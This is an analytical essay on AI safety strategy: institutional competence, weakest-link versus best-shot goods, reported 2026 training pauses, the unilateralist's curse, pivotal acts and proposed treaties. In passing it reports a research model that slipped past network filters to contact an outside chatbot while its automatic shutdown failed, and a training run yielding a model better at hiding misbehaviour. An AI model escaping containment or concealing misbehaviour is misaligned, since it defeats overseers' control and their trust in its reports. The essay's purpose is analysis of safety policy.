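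Companies also have commercial reasons to do some alignment work. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn raw language models into products such as ChatGPT. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or cheats on a programming task. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned. But customers reward only what they can see, so a model that misbehaves less often and one that hides its misbehaviour better, like the one in Google's flawed training run, may sell equally well.

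### Easy, medium and hard problems

How much institutions matter for technical alignment depends on how hard alignment is, which is part of what Carlsmith calls the problem profile. Hubinger uses a graph by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that compares possible levels of difficulty to inventing the steam engine, landing on the Moon, or settling P versus NP, an open question in computer science. People built steam engines without a well-organized research programme, but the Moon landings required one, and nobody knows what kind of institution would settle P versus NP.

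The probabilities in this table are invented. They give the chance of solving alignment in time.

| Difficulty | Weak institutions | Strong institutions | Gain from strong institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Medium | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

If the three levels are equally likely, weak institutions succeed 37% of the time and strong ones 58%. About four-fifths of that improvement comes from the medium problem. Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic is a great company to have if the problem is difficult but within reach of its methods, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem goes well beyond them.

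Pessimists still have reason to care about institutions. Someone who gives an 80% chance that the problem is hard, 15% that it is medium and 5% that it is easy should put the chance of success at about 8% with weak institutions and 19% with strong ones. Two-thirds of the gain comes from the medium case, even though they think it unlikely. Carlsmith also complains that many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". He thinks it is well worth trying to improve the odds in hard cases, though he thinks preparing for the very worst case may not be the best use of extra effort.

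In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said his gloom was mainly about technical problems, not social ones. He expected everyone to die even in a much better social situation, because a handful of cooperating projects or governments couldn't stop someone else from building AGI three months or two years later. But that reason is partly social, because strong institutions could give researchers more time to solve the technical problem. If every country could enforce a halt for thirty years, a task that is hopeless in two years might become difficult but possible.

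The table also implies that competence can create only a limited correlation between success at alignment and success at the other requirements. If the three levels of difficulty are equally likely, and institutions are as likely to be weak as strong, alignment succeeds about 47% of the time. Knowing for certain that institutions are strong would raise this to 58%, while knowing for certain that the problem is easy would raise it to 94%. Good AI regulation is therefore only modest evidence that alignment will succeed, unless it also gives researchers more time.

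The same company may face all three levels in turn. Hubinger is positive about today's models and very worried about future ones. If he is right, a company could succeed for years on the easy version of the problem and then need much better research, checking and discipline for its next model than any earlier model required.

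## Whether a few competent actors can be enough

Most companies and governments may never work to that standard, so some people put their hopes in the few that could. According to Rob Bensinger, Soares expects more from companies than from governments because he thinks the best companies are much closer to being good enough. Whether a competent few can protect everyone else depends on the requirement, because some requirements need only one success anywhere in the world and others need every important actor to succeed.

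### Best shots and weakest links

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described other possibilities. With a *summation* good, contributions add up. For example, each hospital that repairs its software makes a country slightly safer. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. One working vaccine formula can serve everyone, however many other teams failed to find one. With a *weakest-link* good, only the smallest contribution counts. If villagers on a low island each build a stretch of sea wall, the sea will come in over the lowest stretch.

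The economist Scott Barrett later applied this distinction to international problems. One country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world, but smallpox survived until the last country with an outbreak had stopped it.

| Requirement for safe AI | Closest type | What one excellent company can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering an alignment method | Best-shot | Find it and publish it |
| Adopting the method | Weakest-link, if one misaligned system is enough for disaster | Make its own systems safe |
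| Restraint | Weakest-link | Hold back while others continue |
| Security against theft | Weakest-link among companies with dangerous models | Protect its own copy |

Discovery is a best-shot good because knowledge is easy to copy, so one actor's success can serve everyone. This is less true if a method works only on one company's systems, or if several companies announce methods and nobody can tell which one works.

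Adoption of the method is harder to classify. If a single misaligned system could defeat humanity, as Yudkowsky expects, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. If he is right, each developer that adopts the method adds to the defence, which makes adoption closer to a summation good.

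Among developers that could build a dangerous system, restraint is a weakest-link good, meaning that the outcome depends on the least restrained of them. A reckless company with weak models doesn't matter yet, but it may once computing gets cheaper. Security is similar, because a thief who wants a dangerous model will take it from the company that guards it worst. A company that is excellent at research but poor at security can make things worse by building a model that a reckless group then steals.

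### The odds with five companies

Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and none of them affects what the others do. Only one needs to find an alignment method, so if each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Restraint requires all five to hold back, so even if each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

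The contrast is sharper when a minority is very competent. Suppose two of the five each have a 50% chance of finding a method and are certain to hold back if necessary. The other three have no chance of finding a method, and each has a 50% chance of holding back. There is then a 75% chance that somebody finds a method, but only a 12.5% chance that all five hold back. Since the best two already hold back whenever necessary, the chance that all five do so can rise only if the other three change what they do.

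A discovery also has to happen only once, while restraint has to continue until then. If five companies each have an independent 98% chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that all of them hold back for ten years is only 36%.

People's incentives to contribute also depend on the type of good. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would leave the work to others most often when the good was best-shot and least often when it was weakest-link, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. The result makes sense because a second discovery of the same method adds little, whereas a villager who builds a low wall floods their own house too.

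This suggests that companies may underinvest in alignment research even though one success would help them all. It is less encouraging about restraint than it seems, because a villager gains nothing from a flood, while a company that breaks a halt may win the whole market before anything goes wrong. AI developers can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over restraint, even though its benefits depend on the weakest link, the least restrained developer.

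### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2022, a reader of Soares's post on warning shots imagined that people might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without a change in the law, and that this could give safety researchers a couple of years. OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, for about two weeks each time.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, but smaller training runs continued. The company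 reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's incident report. A research model that was meant to be offline found a gap in the network filters and asked an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before a person stopped it. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the run if they couldn't dismiss such an alert within 30 minutes.

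This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, testing them and running them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and describes a new central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

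OpenAI's rivals kept going when it first stopped. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued, days before the August announcement, that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. In September Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement with competitors might be difficult. On 12 September, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant, and that nobody in China was similarly changing their mind.

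One rival, Anthropic, did later delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making its models more capable to working on safety. OpenAI's pauses may have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down, but there is no direct evidence that they caused the slowdown.

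These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without falling behind, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for a year. In August, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said its strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned.

### How a minority might bind the others

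Controlling the supply of chips would reduce the number of companies that have to restrain themselves. If only two of the five could get enough chips, and each had an 80% chance of holding back, there would be a 64% chance that both did, compared with 33% for all five. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei recommends. But mostly governments have the power to control chips, so even a very responsible AI company can only ask for controls. Controls also become less effective as software improves.

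A careful developer with a large lead could stop without being overtaken, but present leads are small. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would use up half of it in a six-week pause. In his September essay, he warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. On Amodei's figures, a three-year slowdown would last at least three times as long as that lead. A lead also doesn't constrain other developers unless the leader uses it for something drastic, such as a pivotal act.

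An agreement between the United States and China could bind many companies at once. If each government had an 80% chance of keeping to a halt, and could enforce it on every company in its territory, there would be a 64% chance that both kept to it. The US government's order to Anthropic in June suggests that a determined government can enforce such a decision quickly. Lifland wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This is a better use of a short lead than waiting, because a treaty could outlast the lead. So far, the two governments have agreed only to talk and to report incidents. They would also have to stop developers elsewhere from catching up.

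Rivals may also copy good standards voluntarily, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. There is other evidence that standards spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features shared by several developers' policies, including commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before adequate protections exist. In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

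But written standards are easier to copy than decisions that require sacrifice, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. Some of the similarity also comes from the law. OpenAI, for example, published a governance framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. Mowshowitz objects on more basic grounds. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and thinks that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, the company encourages others to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

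Any of these methods could also give a few people too much power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards but also defend competition because it helps prevent a concentration of power. A company or country strong enough to stop everyone else would be hard to stop if it turned out to be less wise than it believed.

### The unilateralist's curse

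When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

For example, five well-meaning companies might each be deciding whether to release a system that is too dangerous. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. If any of them can release it alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If release requires three of the five to agree, the chance falls below 1%. A company that acts alone is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. Giving every company a veto would be even safer in this case, but if a system were safe, one company's mistaken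 fear would be enough to block it.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, by which people in this position give weight to the group's view before acting alone. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the others' opinions are independent. Suppose a company that wrongly assesses 5% of systems judges one to be safe, while four rivals that each get 10% wrong judge it dangerous, and the odds were even beforehand. If all five judged independently, there is only about a 0.3% chance that the system is safe, even though the company is more accurate than any single rival. If the four rivals copied one another, they count as a single opinion, and the chance that the system is safe is 68%. A group that believes it is uniquely competent should therefore ask why the others disagree, as well as how good its own judgement is.

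*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support conformity, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede this. People who ignored the consensus have often been right. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) adds that people may already conform more than their private reasoning would justify, in which case a deliberate rule could make them too cautious. These are good reasons to let scientists pursue unpopular ideas. But if Karikó had been wrong about mRNA, her university would have lost little, whereas a company that wrongly believes it can control a superintelligent system may do irreversible harm to everyone. The successes of past dissenters are therefore a poor guide to whether the company should go ahead.

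The curse bears on Amodei's reason for founding Anthropic, which was that a careful company could make AI less dangerous than it would be if the company didn't exist. He may be right, but several companies can believe this about themselves, and those with the most favourable view of their own safety methods will be the most willing to continue. Outside evaluators with real access would help because they could challenge a company's judgement before it acts, and they would help more if they could also stop the company.

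### The society behind the minority

Even a company whose confidence is justified depends on other people to fund it, work for it and allow it to act. OpenAI has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and doesn't expect a profit until at least 2030, so its investors have a lot of influence over how long it can pause. In September, Altman said the company wouldn't go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. It could wait only because private investors were still willing to fund it.

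Staff matter as much as money. Employees' resignations and former researchers' public warnings preceded OpenAI's discussion of a coordinated pause. Amodei's method of spreading good practices also needs talented candidates who care enough about safety to choose their employer based on it. If a society produces few such people, or pays them to work on something else, even the best-run company has fewer of them to hire.

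Competition law can obstruct joint efforts to slow AI development, because regulators are suspicious of rivals that agree to limit what they produce. TechSpot reports that the calls to slow down have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that slowing development to a safe pace will require both collective action by the leading developers and government intervention. The companies that most want to coordinate may therefore need permission from the institutions whose competence is in doubt.

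This dependence on society changes the five-company calculation. Suppose each company in a healthy society has a 35% chance of finding an alignment method and a 95% chance of holding back, each company in a dysfunctional society has chances of 5% and 65%, and the two kinds of society are equally likely. Each company's average chances are still 20% and 80%. But the chance that at least one company finds a method falls from 67% to about 56%, while the chance that all five hold back rises from 33% to about 44%. In the dysfunctional society, those chances are 23% and 12%.

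## How judgements of competence shape safety strategy

People who expect to live in a dysfunctional society have reason to look for plans that need little help from it, while those who expect a healthy one can rely on laws and treaties. But people who share a low opinion of governments still favor different plans. Some have hoped that one company would act alone, and others now campaign for a worldwide treaty.

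### One company acting alone

The plan that relies least on governments is the pivotal act, in which one group, usually using powerful AI, takes a single action meant to end the period of danger. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) gives the usual argument for it in three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. The first group should therefore use its AGI to shut the others down by force, perhaps by hacking their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. Some people who talked to Critch about melting every chip factory were joking, but he had met at least a dozen who seriously wanted an AI company to stop its rivals by force.

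Critch accepts the first two steps but not the conclusion, because the company doesn't have to act alone. Long before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and the outsiders can then help regulate the technology. The White House's reversal after Claude Mythos is good evidence for this. However, the company that revealed the ability was also the first to have its models restricted, which gives other companies a reason not to reveal theirs.

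Critch also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act is harmful. A company planning one would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and these people would probably come to distrust each other too. Rivals who heard of the plan would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company got a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to build or control them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests reaching a safer future through many actions by many people and institutions. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

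One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts are imagining a world where most organizations don't care about the danger, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade it to act. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which having less of one means needing more of the other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill, and someone who ruled the world would need no technical skill, but any realistic plan needs some of both.

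A strategy built on a pivotal act relies on an extraordinarily competent company instead of competent governments. The company would have to solve alignment first, judge correctly that it had done so, and then give up its power. The unilateralist's curse makes the correct judgement especially doubtful, because if several companies could act, the one most likely to do so is the one that most overestimates its success.

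### Why pessimists about government want a treaty

In October 2022 Soares wrote that governments had failed their practice run for AI. Fifteen months later his institute, MIRI (2024), announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. The institute's main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI turned to policy work without coming to believe that governments were competent. It wrote that its policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It had lost hope in technical solutions, partly because the research programme it started in 2017 had largely failed by 2020, and partly because new language models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also gained some hope in persuasion, because policymakers and the public had taken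 warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. For example, the US Senate majority leader opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

Strategy depends on which plan is most likely to work, even if all of them will probably fail, so MIRI could consistently become more pessimistic and also come to favor a treaty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it had once given technical research a 5% chance of preventing catastrophe and a treaty 1%, then lowered research to 1% and raised the treaty to 3%. It would be more pessimistic overall, but a treaty would now be the better choice.

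A halt also requires less technical judgement from governments than most other policies, because officials who ban all large training runs don't need to know which ones are safe. They still need to resist powerful companies and keep the ban in place for a long time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that the halt should last until the world finds "some realistic path forward". If governments wouldn't agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. In its communications strategy, MIRI acknowledges that policymakers usually compromise, but insists that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown will be enough.

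In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took this case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international authority to monitor every large collection of advanced chips, and countries to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre if its owners refuse to stop. Some readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, doubted that countries would keep such a treaty. Another replied that the same doubt would rule out all arms control, yet treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons exist. These treaties show that a treaty is possible, but they didn't require the leading powers to give up a technology that makes them rich.

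Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart thought the institute's main strength was research, and she expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies than by seeking major regulation in the next one to three years. Nearly three years later, Congress still hasn't passed a law on the most advanced models, so she was right about the timing. But companies have so far slowed down for only weeks at a time, far less than MIRI thinks necessary.

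### If regulation is coming anyway

By contrast, Barnett thought the events of 2023 showed that governments would regulate AI whether or not safety advocates campaigned for it, so he advised advocates to work on making the rules good. He preferred careful, expert-guided policymaking to broad public campaigns. He also wanted advocates to look for problems that society wouldn't solve by default, such as value drift, the possibility that the aims of AI systems will slowly change over the long term.

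His advice follows from his forecast. Suppose there is a 90% chance that governments will regulate AI seriously and a 30% chance that the rules will be good enough if they do. The chance of adequate rules is then 27%. Making regulation certain would raise it to only 30%, while adding 10 points to the chance that the rules are good enough would raise it to 36%. But someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance of serious regulation would start from a 6% chance of adequate rules. Adding 10 points to the chance of regulation would raise that to 9%, while adding 10 points to the chance that the rules are good enough would raise it to only 8%.

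Events since then suggest that advocates shouldn't neglect either securing regulation or designing it well. The United States removed its main safety rule in 2025, so regulation was less secure than Barnett expected. The hasty export controls of June 2026 were the kind of badly designed rule he warned about.

### Greenblatt's plans

A planner can prepare for several levels of competence instead of choosing a strategy for the expected one. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, ranks plans by how much political will they require. He also includes a Plan E for a world where almost nobody makes an effort.

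| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The major powers, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of its computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

The time available affects what researchers can try. Ten years would let them study each generation of AI carefully before building the next. A company with a few months would have to hand much of the safety work to AI systems quickly, using methods that Greenblatt expects to be "janky". A small team in Plan D would try to get as much useful research as possible out of the company's models before the company hands control to those models. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before its next main training run is close to the shortest period in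 Plan C.

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he thinks people should concentrate mainly on Plans C and D, where the actions of company leaders and employees matter most. This makes sense if those plans are much more likely to be available. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by 0.68 points. If there is a 70% chance that the world ends up with Plan C or D, lowering the takeover risk under those plans by one point would reduce the overall risk by 0.7 points. Because the two reductions are almost equal, the choice would depend on which is easier to achieve.

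### The deal in AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed version of Plan A. It is a year-by-year story about what the group thinks governments should do, and the group stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

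Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). After several alarming AI systems appear, an American president decides that events are getting out of control, and China agrees to regulate AI jointly. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips and use sales records to find existing ones. They move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can inspect. The authors think inspectors could account for about 98.5% of the chips. The two countries then let companies build more capable systems under a shared ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

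The proposal assumes that China would agree because it is behind, and a guaranteed tie would be better for it than losing the race. Under the proposal, the two countries shouldn't wait much longer than a decade, because the deal might collapse, as other arms agreements have, or a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might catch up. Better chips and software would also make dangerous systems easier to hide.

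Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't expect all this to happen. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and the team gives something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening. They also think there is about a 50% chance that the deal will break down or seriously weaken by 2040. Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts that risk at 35–40% within the first five years. If both estimates are right, a deal that survived its first five years would have about an 80% chance of surviving the next five. That fits the team's hope that better technology, such as reliable lie detection, will make the agreement more stable.

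### Selective optimism

The story assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as they naturally would. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called this assumption so fantastic that smaller problems with the plan didn't matter. The reader also asked which politician could arrange such a deal within three or four years, and thought it would probably take a right-wing president whom the left trusted at least a little.

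Richard Ngo, who gave feedback on drafts, called the approach "selective optimism". He objected that readers can't tell which events are goals and which were included because they seemed realistic. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that the story blurs this distinction and says the authors wish they had done better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends them by arguing that any story in which things go well will contain some unlikely good luck. That is true, but luck with a technical problem is different from luck with a government. If the story is meant to test whether the plan could work, assuming that the government is wise leaves out much of what needs testing.

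Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a frightened government can't draw on a general supply of competence, because states are good at particular tasks. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but bad at letting independent inspectors see what it is doing. The United States has the opposite strengths, and under Plan A each country would suddenly need the other's. Friedman also doubts that both countries would accept the same deal. Sharing research with China would make the agreement attractive in Beijing but hard to sell in Washington, and preserving the American lead would do the reverse. He would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections that either side could reverse.

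His point about task-specific competence fits the evidence on agencies within a single country. But it doesn't prove Plan A is impossible, since governments can acquire new abilities. Staying competent under pressure may be the more serious difficulty. In the story, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, so both governments would have to maintain a complicated agreement while their societies changed faster than ever.

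A failed deal could also leave the world worse off. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson notes that under the deal, the world's computing power would grow about 10,000-fold by 2040, while governments held back the software that could use it most dangerously. By the paper's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year before that growth might take less than a day.

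The plan would put each country's data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would go through with this. For it to work, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the economy. He would rather stop building new computing power at first and let software improve slowly.

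Whether the deal is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% with no deal, 10% if a deal holds, and 60% if it collapses. A deal with an even chance of holding lowers the risk to 35%, and any deal with more than a 40% chance of holding is worthwhile. If the three figures were instead 10%, 5% and 40%, the deal would need an 86% chance of holding. People who are more optimistic about AI should therefore demand more reliable institutions before supporting such a deal.

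Some pessimists prefer Plan S, a full shutdown lasting years or decades. It would be simpler to run, because officials wouldn't have to keep deciding which systems are safe enough to build. Lifland prefers Plan A because he expects any deal to be fragile, and he wants researchers to get useful work from better AI while it lasts. The choice depends on whether one trusts regulators more to judge which systems are safe or to keep a shutdown in place. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo allows that Plan S might even be better.

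Séb Krier, who has worked on AI for the British government, worries more about what competent states would do. He thinks a government could use the systems for monitoring AI to repress its citizens, and he prefers trial and error except for narrow risks such as biological weapons. The authors reply that Plan A would give society ten more years of trial and error, and that an American president can already block an AI company's models. The second point is correct, but it is also a reason to limit the president's power before adding to it.

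### Where effort does the most good

The best use of effort depends partly on whether survival requires both governance and alignment to succeed, or only one of them. Suppose the two succeed or fail independently. If both are required, raising governance's chance of success by 10 percentage points helps only when alignment also succeeds. If either is enough, it helps only when alignment fails.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | Value of 10 more points of governance if both are needed | Value if either is enough |
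|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points of survival | 8 points |
| 80% | 8 points | 2 points |

Two people who are equally pessimistic about alignment can disagree about whether to work on governance if they disagree about whether governments could stop companies from building superintelligence. MIRI thinks a strict halt would keep people safe for as long as it lasted, even with alignment unsolved, so for that period either a halt or solved alignment would be enough. Someone who thinks companies will build superintelligence soon whatever governments do should expect to need both solved alignment and good governance, and should see little value in better rules unless alignment is likely to succeed.

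Good governance can also make alignment more likely by giving researchers time. If it doubles their chance of success from 20% to 40%, and survival requires both governance and alignment, then raising the chance of good governance by 10 percentage points raises the chance of survival by 4 points instead of 2. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends plans that still work if two of their three conditions fail. If each condition has an independent 30% chance of holding, such a plan has about a 66% chance of working, compared with 2.7% for a plan that needs all three. The 66% would be lower if the same incompetence could defeat all three conditions.

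A similar calculation compares improving the odds of meeting one condition with improving the institutions behind all of them. In the two-state model with five conditions, a competent world met each condition 90% of the time and an incompetent one about 33%. With a 30% chance of a competent world, the chance of survival was 18%. Raising the chance of a competent world to 40% adds about 5.9 percentage points to the chance of survival. Raising the chance of meeting a single condition by 10 points in both worlds adds only about 2 points, nearly all from the competent world, because an incompetent one would still usually fail to meet another condition.

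General competence is therefore the better investment if raising the chance of a competent world by 10 points takes less than about 2.9 times the resources needed to improve one condition by the same amount. The earlier pessimist gave a competent world only a 5% chance and thought an incompetent one would meet each condition 10% of the time. On those figures, raising the chance of a competent world by 10 points still adds about 5.9 points to the chance of survival, while improving one condition by 10 points adds only about 0.33. The pessimist should be willing to put about 18 times the resources into competence for the same 10-point gain, although they probably also think competence is harder to improve.

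Nobody knows the real prices, but the cost of a specific project is easier to estimate than the cost of raising general competence. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware for verifying an AI agreement would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A commenter on Soares's post about warning shots gave much of the credit for a recent American drug-pricing law to an eight-year, $100 million campaign. That campaign helped change one policy, and probably did little for the government's general competence. Raising general competence by 10 points could cost far more than any AI safety group has, and many universities, charities and political movements already work on it.

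Some reforms would improve several conditions at once without improving everything a government does. Kokotajlo recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, and building the government's own AI expertise. Whistleblowers could tell researchers which safety methods are failing, regulators which companies are breaking the rules, and rival developers whether a pause is real. If such a reform raised three of the five conditions by 5 points each in both worlds, it would add about 3.3 points to the chance of survival. That is more than a 10-point improvement in one condition would add, and the reform would probably take much less to achieve than general political reform.

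### Whether pessimism makes itself true

Low expectations of institutions can cause the failure they predict. In the earlier game with two AI companies, being careful was the better choice for each company only if it was more than two-thirds sure its rival would be careful too. If a respected forecaster persuaded both to lower that estimate from 70% to 60%, both would switch to going fast, and the forecaster would appear to have been right. Critch's objection to pivotal acts is similar, since a company that plans to sabotage its rivals because they can't be trusted gives them good reason to distrust it.

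Pessimism can also discourage people from checking whether it is justified. MIRI had mostly addressed technical audiences, and it was surprised in 2023 when people outside the field reacted sensibly to its warnings. An article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* that March was the most-read page on the magazine's website for a week. If MIRI had addressed the public years earlier, it might have learned then that people would listen, though they may have listened in 2023 only because they had just seen ChatGPT.

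Believing that alignment is hard can reduce the number of people who try to solve it, though it doesn't make the problem itself harder. One commenter on MIRI's announcement thought that only about 10 to 20 people had ever attempted an original approach, which is too few to show that the problem is hopeless. The commenter worried that widespread hopelessness would discourage others, and noted that physics had seemed stuck for decades before Einstein abandoned its old assumptions about space and time.

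Misplaced hope also does harm. MIRI warns against giving up, but also against adding optimistic assumptions until people are planning for a world that doesn't exist. Suppose a hundred people could give a treaty a 6% chance of success or a technical project a 2% chance, and that each chance is proportional to the number of people working on it. Being honest about the odds might drive some people away, but more than two-thirds would have to leave before the treaty became a worse choice than keeping all hundred on the technical project with false hope.

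Kokotajlo says he expects humanity not to solve these problems in time, yet his team spent most of a year describing how it could, which gives people something to work towards. Alexander's reason for publishing a plan that will probably never be carried out is that governments make their biggest changes during crises, when they adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. Congress did this in 1938, when it passed a stalled drug-safety bill.
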